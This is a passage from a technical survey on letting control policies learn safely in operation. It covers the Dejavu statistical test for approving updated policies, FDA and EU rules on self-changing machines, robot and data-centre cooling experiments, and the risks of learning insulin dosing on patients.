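Dejavu, which Tangri and Calliess published in November 2026, removes both limitations. A program trains a candidate policy in a simulator, starting from the policy now in operation, and then freezes it. The current policy keeps running the real system and recording what happens. For each recorded run, Dejavu computes the weighted cost

$$X = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{t} \min(\rho_t, \rho_{\max})\, c_t,$$

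where $H$ is the length of the run and $\rho_{\max}$ is a cap on the weights, about 2.7 in the experiments. Each cost is weighted only by the decisions made up to that point, since later ones cannot have caused it. The program adds the largest cost that could still arise after the recording ends, which is only about 0.004 for a run of 1,000 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a maximum cost of 1 per step.

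Dejavu uses these scores to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's expected cost on the real system. If the bound is within the cost budget, the candidate replaces the current policy. Otherwise, the current policy keeps running and collects more records until the candidate passes or the program rejects it.

### A test that can stop at any time

With an ordinary statistical test, engineers may not check the result after every run and stop as soon as it looks good. Each extra check is another chance to be misled by luck, so the real error rate rises above the stated one. Dejavu instead uses a test that works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the candidate's average cost is below the limit. After run $n$, the capital is

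$$K_n = K_{n-1}\big(1 + \lambda_n (m - Y_n)\big).$$

Here $Y_n$ is the weighted cost of the run divided by its largest possible value, $m$ is the cost limit on the same scale, and $\lambda_n$ is the size of the bet, which the gambler must choose before seeing the run. If the candidate's true average cost is at or above the limit, the bets don't make money on average, whatever sizes the gambler chooses. The chance that the capital *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. Dejavu approves the candidate when the capital reaches that level, and engineers can check the capital as often as they like.

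Suppose $m = 0.1$ and the allowed error is 5%, so the capital must reach 20. With the largest bet that Dejavu permits, $\lambda = 1/(2(1-m)) \approx 0.56$, each zero-cost run raises the capital by about 5.6%, so 56 of them are enough. A run with the worst possible cost halves the capital, and recovering the loss takes about 13 more zero-cost runs. If the gambler bet twice as much, 29 zero-cost runs would be enough, the same number as in a fixed test of the kind behind the $3/n$ rule. But a single worst-case run would then reduce the capital to zero, and the candidate could never pass.

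Real tests need more data because the largest possible weighted cost is far above the limit. In one of Tangri and Calliess's tasks, that maximum is about 272 and the limit is 5. Even if every run had a weighted cost of zero, the first candidate would need 427 runs of 1,000 steps. By their lower bound, a candidate whose true cost is 3 needs at least 1,060 runs on average, which is more than a day of operation at ten decisions a second, and one whose true cost is 4.5 needs at least 4,200. A safe policy can therefore fail the test because its cost is too close to the limit.

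To save data, Dejavu rejects a candidate policy early if the remaining runs are unlikely to be enough for approval. The only mistake this rule can make is rejecting a good policy.

### One error allowance for an unlimited number of updates

Dejavu divides a single error allowance among all the tests it will ever run. In the experiments the allowance was 7.5%. Half of it becomes available for the first policy in operation, a sixth for the second, a twelfth for the third and so on, following

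$$\frac{1}{(k+1)(k+2)}, \qquad k = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$$

These fractions add up to 1, so the allowance never runs out. But if each test had only its own share, later tests would need more and more data, so Dejavu gives a successful test's share to the next policy's first test. If the approved policy is safe, the test made no error and its share is still available. If the policy is unsafe, the guarantee has already failed, and later errors don't affect the chance of at least one failure.

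With the settings in the experiments, the first candidate gets an error allowance of 1.9%. If Dejavu approves every candidate, the allowance rises to 2.7% for the second and 3.2% for the third, and eventually approaches 4.8%. If Dejavu rejects the first candidate, the next gets 0.9% and the one after that 0.3%. Dejavu can test these later candidates on the same records plus any new ones, because the same policy is still running. After an approval, Dejavu starts a new set of records.

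Tangri and Calliess allowed another 2.5% for the possibility that the starting policy was unsafe. The probability that at least one deployed policy exceeds the cost limit is then at most 10%, however many updates follow. The cost limit applies only to the expected cost, as with any cost budget.

### What a bad simulator costs

Dejavu uses the simulator to produce candidates but not to calculate the bound, so a poor simulator increases the data needed without weakening the safety guarantee. If the simulator is too optimistic, it produces candidates whose real costs are near or above the limit. Those near the limit need more data, and those above it should fail. If all of them fail, the machine keeps its current policy.

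The guarantee depends on four assumptions:

- **Costs have a known maximum.** If one collision can cost far more than the assumed maximum, the bound is too low.
- **Weights never exceed the cap.** If they do, the program counts some costs at less than their full weight and underestimates the danger.
- **The candidate is independent of the current policy's records.** If a program trains or selects the candidate with the same records that later test it, the candidate may pass because it fits their accidental features.
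- **The starting policy is safe.** Engineers can test this directly on the policy's own runs.

The assumption about weights is the easiest to violate. Suppose the current policy almost always brakes 2.5 m from the wall, while a candidate trained with unrealistically strong brakes would almost always coast there. Nearly every recorded run gets a weight close to zero. The few runs in which the cart coasted should get very large weights, but the cap prevents this. The weighted cost is therefore near zero, and the candidate looks very safe even though it would crash.

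Before capping, the average weight should be exactly 1 at every step, so an average well below 1 after capping shows that the estimate is missing part of the candidate's behaviour. Dejavu tries to prevent this by penalising candidates during training for differing from the current policy. The permitted difference can be tiny. For example, with two actions per step and runs of 1,000 steps, changing an action's probability from 0.5 to 0.508 keeps the weight under a cap of 2.7 in all but a few percent of runs. Larger improvements therefore require a series of approved updates.

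The average capped weight was 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98 in the three experimental tasks, so the assumption did not hold exactly and the theorem does not strictly cover these experiments. If the value were 0.80 at every step, the program could in the worst case underestimate the cost by 20, in a task where the limit was 5. The true error was probably much smaller, because early steps count most and their weights have had less time to grow.

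The independence assumption complicates testing for a system that learns directly from its own operation. The system trains on the current policy's records, so it must set aside other records for the test. Even a rejection gives engineers information about the test records, so they can't use it to make the next candidate more cautious and then test that candidate on the same records. They may still use records from earlier policies to improve the simulator.

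Dejavu also requires independent runs with the same distribution of starting states, and a system that does not change. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many systems run without resets and change over time.

### The experiments

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated tasks, using a second simulator in place of the real system. A two-legged runner had to stay below 3.21 m/s, a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding 16 hazard zones, and an agent had to cross a small frozen lake without stepping on icy tiles. Tangri and Calliess deliberately made the training simulators too optimistic. For example, in the second simulator the runner's motors were 10% to 30% stronger, so it would run faster than expected, and moves on the lake succeeded 30% to 40% of the time instead of 50%.

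Over 20 training runs per task, Dejavu stayed within its 10% error allowance and earned more reward than the other safe methods. High-confidence policy improvement was also safe but hardly improved on its starting policy. SPiDR was safe but needed trials in the "real" environment to tune its uncertainty penalty for each task. A standard method that learned directly in that environment earned the most reward but often deployed policies that broke the limit.

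Dejavu's improvement took an average of 9.6 million steps for the runner and 8.7 million for the robot, out of a maximum of 10 million. At ten decisions a second, 9.6 million steps take about eleven days of continuous operation. That would be reasonable for a fleet of carts already in use, but not for a laboratory robot that someone has to supervise. Twenty runs are too few to confirm a 10% error rate, since even twenty runs without an error would be compatible with a rate as high as 13.9%.

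### Approval in advance: medical devices in the United States

A manufacturer also needs legal permission to change a product that is already in use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, lets manufacturers use their original application to request permission for future changes. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan for such changes describe the changes themselves, the methods for developing, validating and installing them, and an assessment of their impact. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) suggests that this may be particularly useful for devices designed to change over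 time.

FDA issued draft guidance on predetermined change control plans in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, 2024). The current version dates from August 2025.

Such a plan suits a series of frozen versions. A manufacturer could name a test like Dejavu as the validation method and state the cost limit, the error allowance and what happens after a rejection. FDA would still have to accept average cost as a measure of harm to patients. A device that changed its policy after every patient would be harder to fit in, because it would have to validate each change before using it.

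### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies some AI systems as high-risk, including safety components of certain products that need an outside assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the act in July 2026. Under its new definition, a component has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, as a learned safety filter is.

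A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. This is a change that alters the system's intended purpose, or one that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the act's requirements. If a system continues to learn, changes to the system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification, provided that the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the original assessment. The provider therefore has to predict the effects of continued learning, which is easier for a policy confined by a fixed filter than for one that can acquire entirely new behaviour.

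Different rules apply to learning before sale. The act lets providers test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions for up to six months, extendable once by another six. The Omnibus made this option available for more products. It also lets member states allow such tests for machinery and some other products, under a plan agreed between the provider and the authorities. These tests are meant to check whether a system meets the act's requirements. For a system that learns during the trial, a better option may be a *regulatory sandbox*, in which a provider develops a system under an authority's supervision for a limited time, because the stated purposes of sandboxes include training.

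The Omnibus also postponed several deadlines, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) sets out:

| Requirement | Original date | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
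| At least one regulatory sandbox in operation per member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

### Machines that change their own behaviour

The warehouse cart would mainly fall under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027. The Omnibus removed machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Sandboxes under the AI Act will be open to machinery only to the extent that the Commission has added these requirements. The Machinery Regulation exempts machines built specially for temporary research use in laboratories, so it would not cover most of the robot experiments described so far.

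The regulation allows "self-evolving behaviour" but sets limits on it. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the intended way. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. It must also record data about its safety decisions, and this data must be kept for a year.

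The strictest rule concerns the safety functions. The manufacturer must set their limits in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during the learning phase. A cart could keep learning faster routes while its safety filter stayed fixed. But a filter that gradually permits higher speeds, as in the exploration methods described earlier, would be much harder to justify. The manufacturer would have to show in advance that no such change could become hazardous, which is difficult when the purpose of the exploration is to find out where the hazards are.

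Changes that the manufacturer planned are not substantial modifications under the Machinery Regulation. An unplanned change is one only if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and also requires new protective devices or new measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. The control system must keep a log of each version of safety software for five years after its upload. If every self-update counted as an upload, a filter that changed once a minute would add more than half a million versions to the log each year.

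None of these rules explicitly bans continuous updating, and a task policy that keeps learning behind a fixed filter could plausibly comply with the European rules. The only practical option today is to use frozen, tested versions of the filter itself and of any policy whose own behaviour has to be shown to be safe. Dejavu's bound applies to one fixed candidate, so it would no longer hold if the policy kept changing after approval. A manufacturer can still let a copy of the policy learn continuously in the background and install a frozen version whenever one passes the test.

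## Robots and industrial plants that have learned in operation

Researchers have tested most of the filters described so far on simulated machines. When a filter ran on hardware, the policy it filtered had often stopped learning, as with the silicone limb and the humanoid in *FAITH*. But some robots and cooling plants have learned while operating, sometimes within minutes. In most of these cases, something simpler than a learned filter prevented damage, such as a person ready to take over or a limit on how hard an arm could push.

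### A legged robot that rarely fell

*Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) describes how researchers at Google taught a four-legged robot to walk using little energy, to walk with its left and right feet close together, and to balance on two diagonally opposite legs. They wanted the robot to learn without ever falling.

The task policy acted until the robot entered a *trigger set*, the states in which it was close to falling, for example because its body was tilted too far, but could still recover. A recovery policy then took over until an approximate model of the robot predicted that the coming states would all be safe. As in the drone experiments, the task policy lost reward whenever it triggered a takeover.

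The researchers derived the trigger set from the positions in which the robot's feet could still stop a fall, then adjusted it on the real robot while a random policy was in control. The safety filter therefore combined a hand-designed test for danger with a trained fallback policy. Yang presents the lack of a neural network in the test as an advantage, because such networks can become unreliable in unfamiliar situations.

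In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, the robot learned a low-energy walk and a narrow walk from scratch without falling. Use of the recovery policy dropped from 20% to almost zero for the low-energy walk. In the narrow walk, the feet were 9 cm apart, about 41% closer than normal. The balancing task was much harder: its policy needed pretraining in simulation, the robot fell four times, and use of the recovery policy dropped only from about 82.5% to 67.5%. The paper reports a total of 115 minutes of hardware time.

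Only part of the system was learned from scratch. The task policy chose quantities such as the stepping frequency and where to place the feet, and a conventional controller calculated the motor torques. The policy therefore never had to learn to hold the robot up, which is where an untrained walker would fall most often.

### A person ready to take over

Robot arms can crush what they handle. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that learned entirely on real arms. Its tasks included inserting a memory card into a motherboard, assembling a shelf and fitting a timing belt over pulleys. Most took 1 to 2.5 hours to learn, including pauses and computing time, and the timing belt took six hours.

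An operator first steers the arm by hand to record 20 to 30 demonstrations. Further recordings train a classifier that recognises success from camera images, so nobody has to score each attempt. During training, the operator watches the arm and can take control at any moment with a 3D mouse. The program stores these corrections with both the demonstrations and the robot's own experience. It draws half of every training batch from each store, so it trains on each correction more often than on each of the robot's own attempts.

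The operator intervened often at first, but the intervention rate fell to zero as the policies improved. Each final policy succeeded in all 100 of its test trials. Policies that learned by imitation from a similar amount of human help succeeded in about half of theirs. (By the formula for clean test records, 100 successes are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 3%.)

Luo and colleagues intervened both to prevent damage and to help when the arm got stuck, and these corrections were essential for learning. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the policy for the memory card succeeded in 48% of trials and the one for a car dashboard in none. The intervention rate therefore measures how much help the policy needed and is a poor measure of how often it was in danger.

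A second protection worked without any judgement of danger. For tasks involving contact, a low-level *impedance controller* made the arm behave as if a spring connected it to its target position. The force on a stationary arm is roughly

$$F = K\,(x_{\text{target}} - x),$$

where $K$ is the stiffness of the spring and $x$ is the arm's actual position. If the controller never lets the target get more than a distance $\Delta$ ahead of the arm, the steady force cannot exceed $K\Delta$. For example, with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m and a limit of 1 cm, the arm pushes with at most 10 N, about the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar. The policy can then try random actions against a motherboard without pushing hard enough to break it. Luo and colleagues report that the training did not damage the delicate components, and the assembled computer started up.

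Neither protection covered every task. The policy commanded forces directly when flipping an object in a pan or whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. The operator also gave no corrections during Jenga training, because the whip moves too fast for a person to intervene. Learning was still acceptable because a collapsed toy tower does almost no damage. Human supervision would also protect the cart from the earlier sections poorly. If the supervisor needs half a second to react, a cart at 2 m/s travels a metre before the brakes engage.

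### Rules that replace the operator

An operator who has to watch every minute of training is expensive and gets tired. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, replaced most of this work with geometric rules derived from a single demonstration. Their system, AutoSERL, intervenes in two situations:

- **The arm strays.** The program compares the arm's position with a section of the demonstrated path that moves forward over time. If the arm is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in this section, and moving there would not take it backwards along the path, the program steers it to within 5 mm of that point.
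- **The arm gets stuck.** If the arm makes almost no progress for 20 steps near the target object, the program moves it back to a recovery point and replays part of the demonstration.

The person recording the demonstration keeps the arm clear of obstacles, so steering towards the demonstrated path also steers away from collisions. The arm could also move only within a small space, for example one about 6 cm wide, 6 cm deep and 17 cm high when inserting a plug.

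AutoSERL learned six tasks, including inserting plugs, hanging up small objects and opening a drawer. Each took 8 to 45 minutes of real-world training and ended with 50 successes in 50 trials. AutoSERL needed 154 minutes in total for the six tasks, while HIL-SERL needed 237 minutes to reach the same success rate. A person still had to label each attempt as a success or a failure. The experiments measured success and training time, not collisions, so they provide little direct evidence on safety.

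Two further tests show that interventions can do harm. Without the rule for stuck arms, AutoSERL did worse than a version with no interventions at all, because steering the arm towards the path sometimes led it into positions where it was almost stuck. On the drawer task, a policy that received interventions throughout training improved for about 19,500 steps and then got worse. AutoSERL therefore turns interventions off once the policy completes the task in an episode with fewer than ten interventions. This is sensible for a teaching aid but would be dangerous for a safety filter, since a policy that succeeds once can still make a rare mistake later.

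Fixed rules also transferred poorly to other tasks. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, compared several systems on five tasks with a real arm, such as inserting a USB plug and folding a towel:

| System | Average success rate | Human intervention rate |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene, with an intervention rule learned in advance | 83.7% | 18.8% |
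| UniIntervene++, with an intervention rule learned during training | 89.7% | 0.8% |

In UniIntervene++, a network repeatedly chooses between three controllers: the policy being trained, one that corrects towards a demonstrated path, and a program that performs the task from estimated object positions. The network learns to maximise the task reward minus penalties for using either of the last two controllers and for taking a long time. At regular intervals, the system makes the policy work alone, which shows whether it still needs help.

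This comes close to a learned filter, because a network determines when another controller should take over. But the network estimates which controller is most likely to complete the task efficiently, and its reward has no term for danger other than task failure. Lin and colleagues keep human takeover as a separate safety override. The 0.8% rate therefore means that a person rarely had to help, not that the robot could have worked safely alone.

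### A shield that responds to errors in its model

*Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Lu, Gosain and colleagues, 2025) applied a safety filter while the robot was learning. The filter is based on the same theory as the safety critics described earlier, but it uses an approximate model of the robot instead of a critic trained on failures. It also estimates how much the real robot's behavior differs from this model in different situations, and becomes more conservative where the difference matters for safety.

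Suppose the model assumes the cart brakes at 1 m/s², but it manages only 0.8 m/s² on one stretch of floor. A filter that accounts for this requires 2.5 m to stop from 2 m/s on that stretch and 2 m everywhere else. A fixed margin large enough for the worst stretch would slow the cart down on the whole floor.

With this filter, a TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled robot, learned in the real world with minimal human intervention. The filter can work with any learning algorithm that reuses data from earlier policies. The experiment is close to deployment without an accurate simulator, since it used a rough model and real measurements instead. However, a slow wheeled robot is easy to protect because it can stop safely at almost any moment.

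### Large pretrained policies

The newest systems start from a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The model has learned from many demonstrations, so its first attempts at a task are reasonable. Reinforcement learning then improves the steps where the model tends to fail.

In 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced Recap, a method that learns from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections by human operators. It is meant to bring broad improvement over long tasks. The company's newer method, RL tokens, focuses on the most delicate part of a task, such as aligning a screwdriver with a tiny screw, and learns from minutes or hours of real experience. People do much of the supervision. *From Pretraining to Proficiency* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in every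 attempt a person hands control to the learning policy, labels the result and restores the scene.

Two systems from September 2026 remove most of this work. *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FIND, which avoids most resets by choosing each task to fit the scene the last attempt left. If that attempt left a cube in the bowl, for example, the robot can practise taking it out. A commercial AI model identifies the feasible tasks from the scene and later judges from two photographs whether the attempt succeeded. The robot practises its weakest tasks most often.

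The pretrained model in FIND stays frozen, and a small second network learns to correct its actions by a limited amount. A critic decides whether to use each correction. The robot carries out the corrected action only if

$$Q(s, a_{\text{corrected}}) - Q(s, a_{\text{frozen}}) > \delta,$$

where $Q$ is the average estimate of ten networks and $\delta$ is a threshold. Otherwise it carries out the frozen model's action.

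This gate has the same form as a threshold filter with a fallback policy, and the robot improved much less without it. But the critic $Q$ predicts success at the task, so if a quick, rough movement scratches the drawer but opens it more reliably, the critic will learn to score that movement higher. To turn the gate into a safety filter, engineers would have to train a second critic to predict harm.

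Fang and colleagues designed the robot's tasks in reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer, which meant that few mistakes had lasting consequences. In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts, and a person had to restore the scene 30 times, or about once every twelve minutes. In 21 cases the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. Averaged over five training runs, the success rate on eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%.

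Su and colleagues call their own system PARTS. It practises only the steps at which the pretrained model often fails. A person identifies these steps and specifies which movements the learner may change and by how much. AI coding agents then write ordinary programs that detect when such a step begins, judge the result and, where possible, reset the scene. The robot carries out the action

$$a = a_{\text{frozen}} + B\,M\,u, \qquad -1 \le u \le 1,$$

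where $u$ is the learned correction, $M$ is 1 for movements that the learner may change and 0 for all others, and $B$ is the largest permitted change. When the robot sorted Lego bricks, for example, the learner could change only how far the gripper opened, by at most half of its range.

Such narrow learning is fast. After 17 minutes of real practice, the share of bricks sorted in time rose from 54% to 82%. After 29 minutes on another task, the robot unplugged a cable and plugged it into a second router in 19 of 20 trials, up from 10 before practice. Su and colleagues quadrupled the success rate on the hardest task, putting two earbuds into their case. People gave no corrections during practice, but they checked the program's judgements in the earbud task and reset scenes that the robot could not restore, such as when an earbud fell on the floor.

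Freezing the pretrained model also preserved its existing abilities. With the same practice time, a competing method that kept training the model reduced its success with the cable from 10 in 20 attempts to 4 in 20.

Limits on the correction make exploration less risky, but they guarantee safety only if every action within the limits is safe. Near the edge of the viable set, a small change can cause a failure. Suppose a frozen policy brakes the cart at 1 m/s² from 2 m away, just enough to stop it at the wall, and the learner may change the braking by 0.1 m/s². At 0.9 m/s², the cart hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s. Sorting Lego bricks has no such edge, since the worst likely result of a bad grip is a dropped brick.

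In *KinetIQ Ascend*, the robotics company Humanoid describes running reinforcement learning "directly in the real world, on production tasks, around the clock". Its stated aims are to improve reliability and to work faster than humans can.

Learned danger detectors also exist for such robots, but so far they have been used only with policies that were no longer learning. *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to predict how likely a collision or a dropped object is and how soon it would happen. About once a second, another network decides whether to continue, save the current position as safe, or move the arm back to a saved position and let the policy try again. In tests on 24 simulated tasks and three real ones, this reduced hazards by roughly 70% with almost no loss of task success.

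Lou and colleagues trained the second network in simulation. The detector would need fresh data if the policy were still learning, as any learned filter would. Moving the arm back also cannot undo damage such as a broken glass. One decision per second would be too slow for the cart, which travels 2 m in that time.

### Cooling plants

The longest experience with learning in live operation comes from data-centre cooling. The fans, pumps and chillers that keep thousands of servers from overheating use a great deal of electricity. A detailed simulator would have to reproduce the airflow around every rack and the behaviour of all the cooling equipment, but the plant's own sensors already record how temperatures respond to each change of settings.

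Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control*, used such measurements to control the air on the server floor of a large data centre. Fans there blow hot air over coils filled with cold water, and the learner set the fan speeds and the water valves. It fitted a linear model, which in its simplest form is

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + C w_t.$$

Here $x_t$ contains the temperatures and air pressures, $u_t$ contains the settings, and $w_t$ contains influences the learner cannot control, such as heat from the servers. The learner had to estimate the numbers in $A$, $B$ and $C$.

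The program collected data by changing each setting at random, in small steps and within a range that the engineers considered safe. After a few hours, it had a usable model. It then planned several steps ahead, carried out the first step, measured the result and planned again. It kept conditions within limits and ran the floor more efficiently than the existing controllers. The fixed range kept the exploration safe, and the program used no learned filter.

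*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that Google used in several of its data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The system discarded combinations that would break a safety limit or for which the networks' predictions were too uncertain. The data centre's own control system then checked the chosen settings against limits set by the operators, who could return to the ordinary controller at any time. Energy savings grew from about 12% to around 30% over some months as the system collected more data.

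*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports live experiments at two commercial sites, with energy savings of about 9% and 13%. The controller first learned from records of the existing rule-based controller. Its networks predicted energy use and the quantities that had to stay within limits, so it could reject settings that seemed likely to break a limit. This rejection step was a learned filter in the sense used here, although the system also had fixed limits and the old controller as backups.

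Luo, Paduraru and colleagues name evaluation, learning from old records and staying within limits as their main difficulties. Evaluation is hard because cooling energy depends on the weather and the number of people in the building, so a cool week can make a policy look better than it is. The old records were of limited use because they came from a rule-based controller, which always reacts to given conditions in the same way. Kushwaha and Biron had the same problem with their drone data.

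Cooling suits this kind of learning mainly because it is slow. Suppose the temperature rises at a rate $r$ when the learner makes a bad choice, the sensors reveal the problem after a time $t_1$, and the old controller needs a further time $t_2$ to stop the rise. The learner then has to stay below the limit by a margin of

$$r\,(t_1 + t_2).$$

If a room warms by 0.2 °C a minute, the program checks it every five minutes and the old controller needs ten minutes to stop the warming, the margin is 3 °C. That margin is practical, and it can be calculated without training a critic on data from overheated servers. If a fault made the room warm by 2 °C a minute, the margin would be 30 °C, and this simple approach would fail.

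A cooling plant's instruments matter because they directly measure how close a room is to its temperature limit, whereas no single sensor measures how close a robot is to dropping a cup. The plant's existing controller serves as a fallback policy and has years of operating records. The plant also runs without resets, and an electricity meter provides the reward.

Slow processes produce data slowly. A program that decides every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year, as many as a robot deciding ten times a second makes in under three hours. The plant also goes through each season only once a year, so a policy that learned in spring has no experience of a heatwave. This is a good reason to keep the old controller ready long after the learner has begun to outperform it.

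### What kept each system safe

The table includes two earlier experiments, the surgical robot of *Recovery RL* and the race car of SOOPER, in which a learned filter supervised a policy while the policy trained on hardware.

| System | Real training | Simulator | Main source of safety | Learned filter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's legged robot (Yang) | 115 minutes for three skills | for one skill | hand-designed trigger, trained recovery policy | no |
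| HIL-SERL (Luo and colleagues) | 1 to 2.5 hours for most tasks | none | human operator, limited force | no |
| AutoSERL (Liu, Yu and colleagues) | 8 to 45 minutes per task | none | geometric rules, small range of movement | no |
| UniIntervene++ (Lin and colleagues) | five tasks | none | human override | no, its network judges task value |
| TurtleBot 2 (Lu and colleagues) | one wheeled robot | approximate model | filter that adapts to model errors | partly |
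| FIND (Fang and colleagues) | 6 hours in one run | none | limited corrections, reversible tasks | no, its critic judges task value |
| PARTS (Su and colleagues) | 17 and 29 minutes on two tasks | none | limited corrections to a frozen policy | no |
| Surgical robot (Thananjeyan and colleagues) | three runs | none | critic and recovery policy trained on real violations | yes |
| Race car (Wendl and colleagues) | five runs per version | for the first policy | learned cost forecast, fallback policy | yes |
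| Server floor (Lazic and colleagues) | a few hours of exploration | none | fixed range of settings | no |
| Google's data centres (Gamble and Gao) | months | none | operators' limits, old controller | partly |
| Two commercial buildings (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues) | live experiments at two sites | none | fixed limits, old controller | partly |

A learned filter was the main protection in only two of the twelve systems, and neither ruled out every collision. In three other systems, learning contributed to the filter, but a physical model, fixed limits or an older controller provided much of the protection.

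Nearly every successful system began with demonstrations, a pretrained policy, a conventional controller or years of operating records, so it spent little time acting at random. Most learners controlled only a few variables, such as the gripper opening or a fan speed. Mistakes, such as a dropped brick, a stuck plug or a room that warmed by a degree, either did little harm or developed slowly enough for someone to correct them.

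Researchers choose tasks that they can make safe, and successful experiments are more likely to be published. The published results are therefore strong evidence that real-world learning can work without an accurate simulator under favourable conditions, but weak evidence about fast machines near people. They also don't show that learned filters are inadequate, since most of these projects didn't need one. Filters will be needed more as engineers remove human supervision. UniIntervene++ has already reduced the operator's share of the work to under 1%, but someone still has to be present for the rare occasions when the robot is about to break something.

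## Learning by trial on patients

A patient cannot return to the state before a treatment, whereas a robot that drops a brick can pick up another and try again from the same position. Some harm is permanent, and each treatment acts on a body that the last one has changed. Patients also differ from each other and from one day to the next. Gong, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward adaptive therapeutic timing* that a dosing rule can suit a large group and still be wrong for an individual.

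Insulin dosing has all of these difficulties. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they inject it or wear a pump. Doctors usually aim to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre of blood). Moderately high glucose does damage over years, but very low glucose can quickly cause a seizure, unconsciousness or death.

### Delayed effects and hidden differences

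Injected insulin works for several hours, so a learner has to choose the next dose before it has observed the full effect of the last one. Suppose one unit eventually lowers someone's glucose by 50 mg/dL, but only a fifth of this drop happens in the first hour. If the person starts at 200 mg/dL, two units would eventually bring them down to 100, but after an hour the reading is still 180. A policy that ignores the insulin still at work would give another 1.6 units to remove the remaining 80, and glucose would fall toward $200 - 3.6\times 50 = 20$ mg/dL, which can be fatal.

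A pump cannot take insulin back. It can only stop giving more, and the person then has to eat sugar or get emergency treatment. Let $G$ be the current glucose, $I$ the units of insulin that have yet to act, and $S$ the drop that each unit causes. Ignoring meals and exercise, a person who eats nothing stays out of danger only if

$$G - S\,I \ge 70.$$

One hour after the first dose, $G$ is 180 and $I$ is 1.6, so with $S=50$ the person's glucose ends up at 100. Someone with the same reading and the same remaining insulin, but with $S=80$, ends up at 52. $S$ has the same role as the strength of the cart's brakes, except that it differs between people, changes with exercise and illness, and no sensor measures it.

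### The duty not to give a worse treatment

Doctors may normally assign treatments at random only while experts are uncertain which one is better. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman named this condition *clinical equipoise* in 1987. A learner that explores will gradually end this uncertainty as it collects data on which treatment works better. Each further exploratory choice then gives a patient a treatment that the learner estimates to be worse.

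This does not make learning during treatment worse than an ordinary trial. Suppose treatment A cures 60% of patients and treatment B cures 50%. A trial that splits 1,000 patients equally cures about 50 fewer people than giving everyone A. A learner that soon favours A, and gives B to only 200 patients, cures about 20 fewer. This argument works only if both treatments were acceptable from the start, and an insulin dose that an untrained policy picks at random is unacceptable. A benefit to later patients cannot justify such a dose, so the comparison of total harm used for warehouse carts is not enough here.

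Health care researchers therefore generally recommend developing or checking a policy on existing records or in realistic simulations, according to Rim's proposal for safer digital treatments, *SAFE_DTx* (2026). *Bootstrapping Personalized Insulin Therapy via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that learning a patient's insulin policy from scratch also takes extensive exploration, often more than is practical.

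### Virtual patients

Most of this research uses the UVA/Padova simulator, which the University of Virginia (UVA) and the University of Padova developed. It follows glucose and insulin through the body as if through connected tanks. Leaving out exercise, the glucose in the blood, $G_p$, changes at the rate

$$\dot G_p = P + R - F - E - k_1 G_p + k_2 G_t.$$

The liver adds glucose at rate $P$ and meals add it at rate $R$. The brain and nerves use it at a constant rate $F$, and the kidneys remove it at rate $E$ when its level is high. The last two terms describe exchange with the other tissues, which hold an amount $G_t$. Insulin lowers $P$ and makes the tissues use glucose faster, but only after it passes from under the skin into the blood. A virtual patient is one set of values for the constants in these equations.

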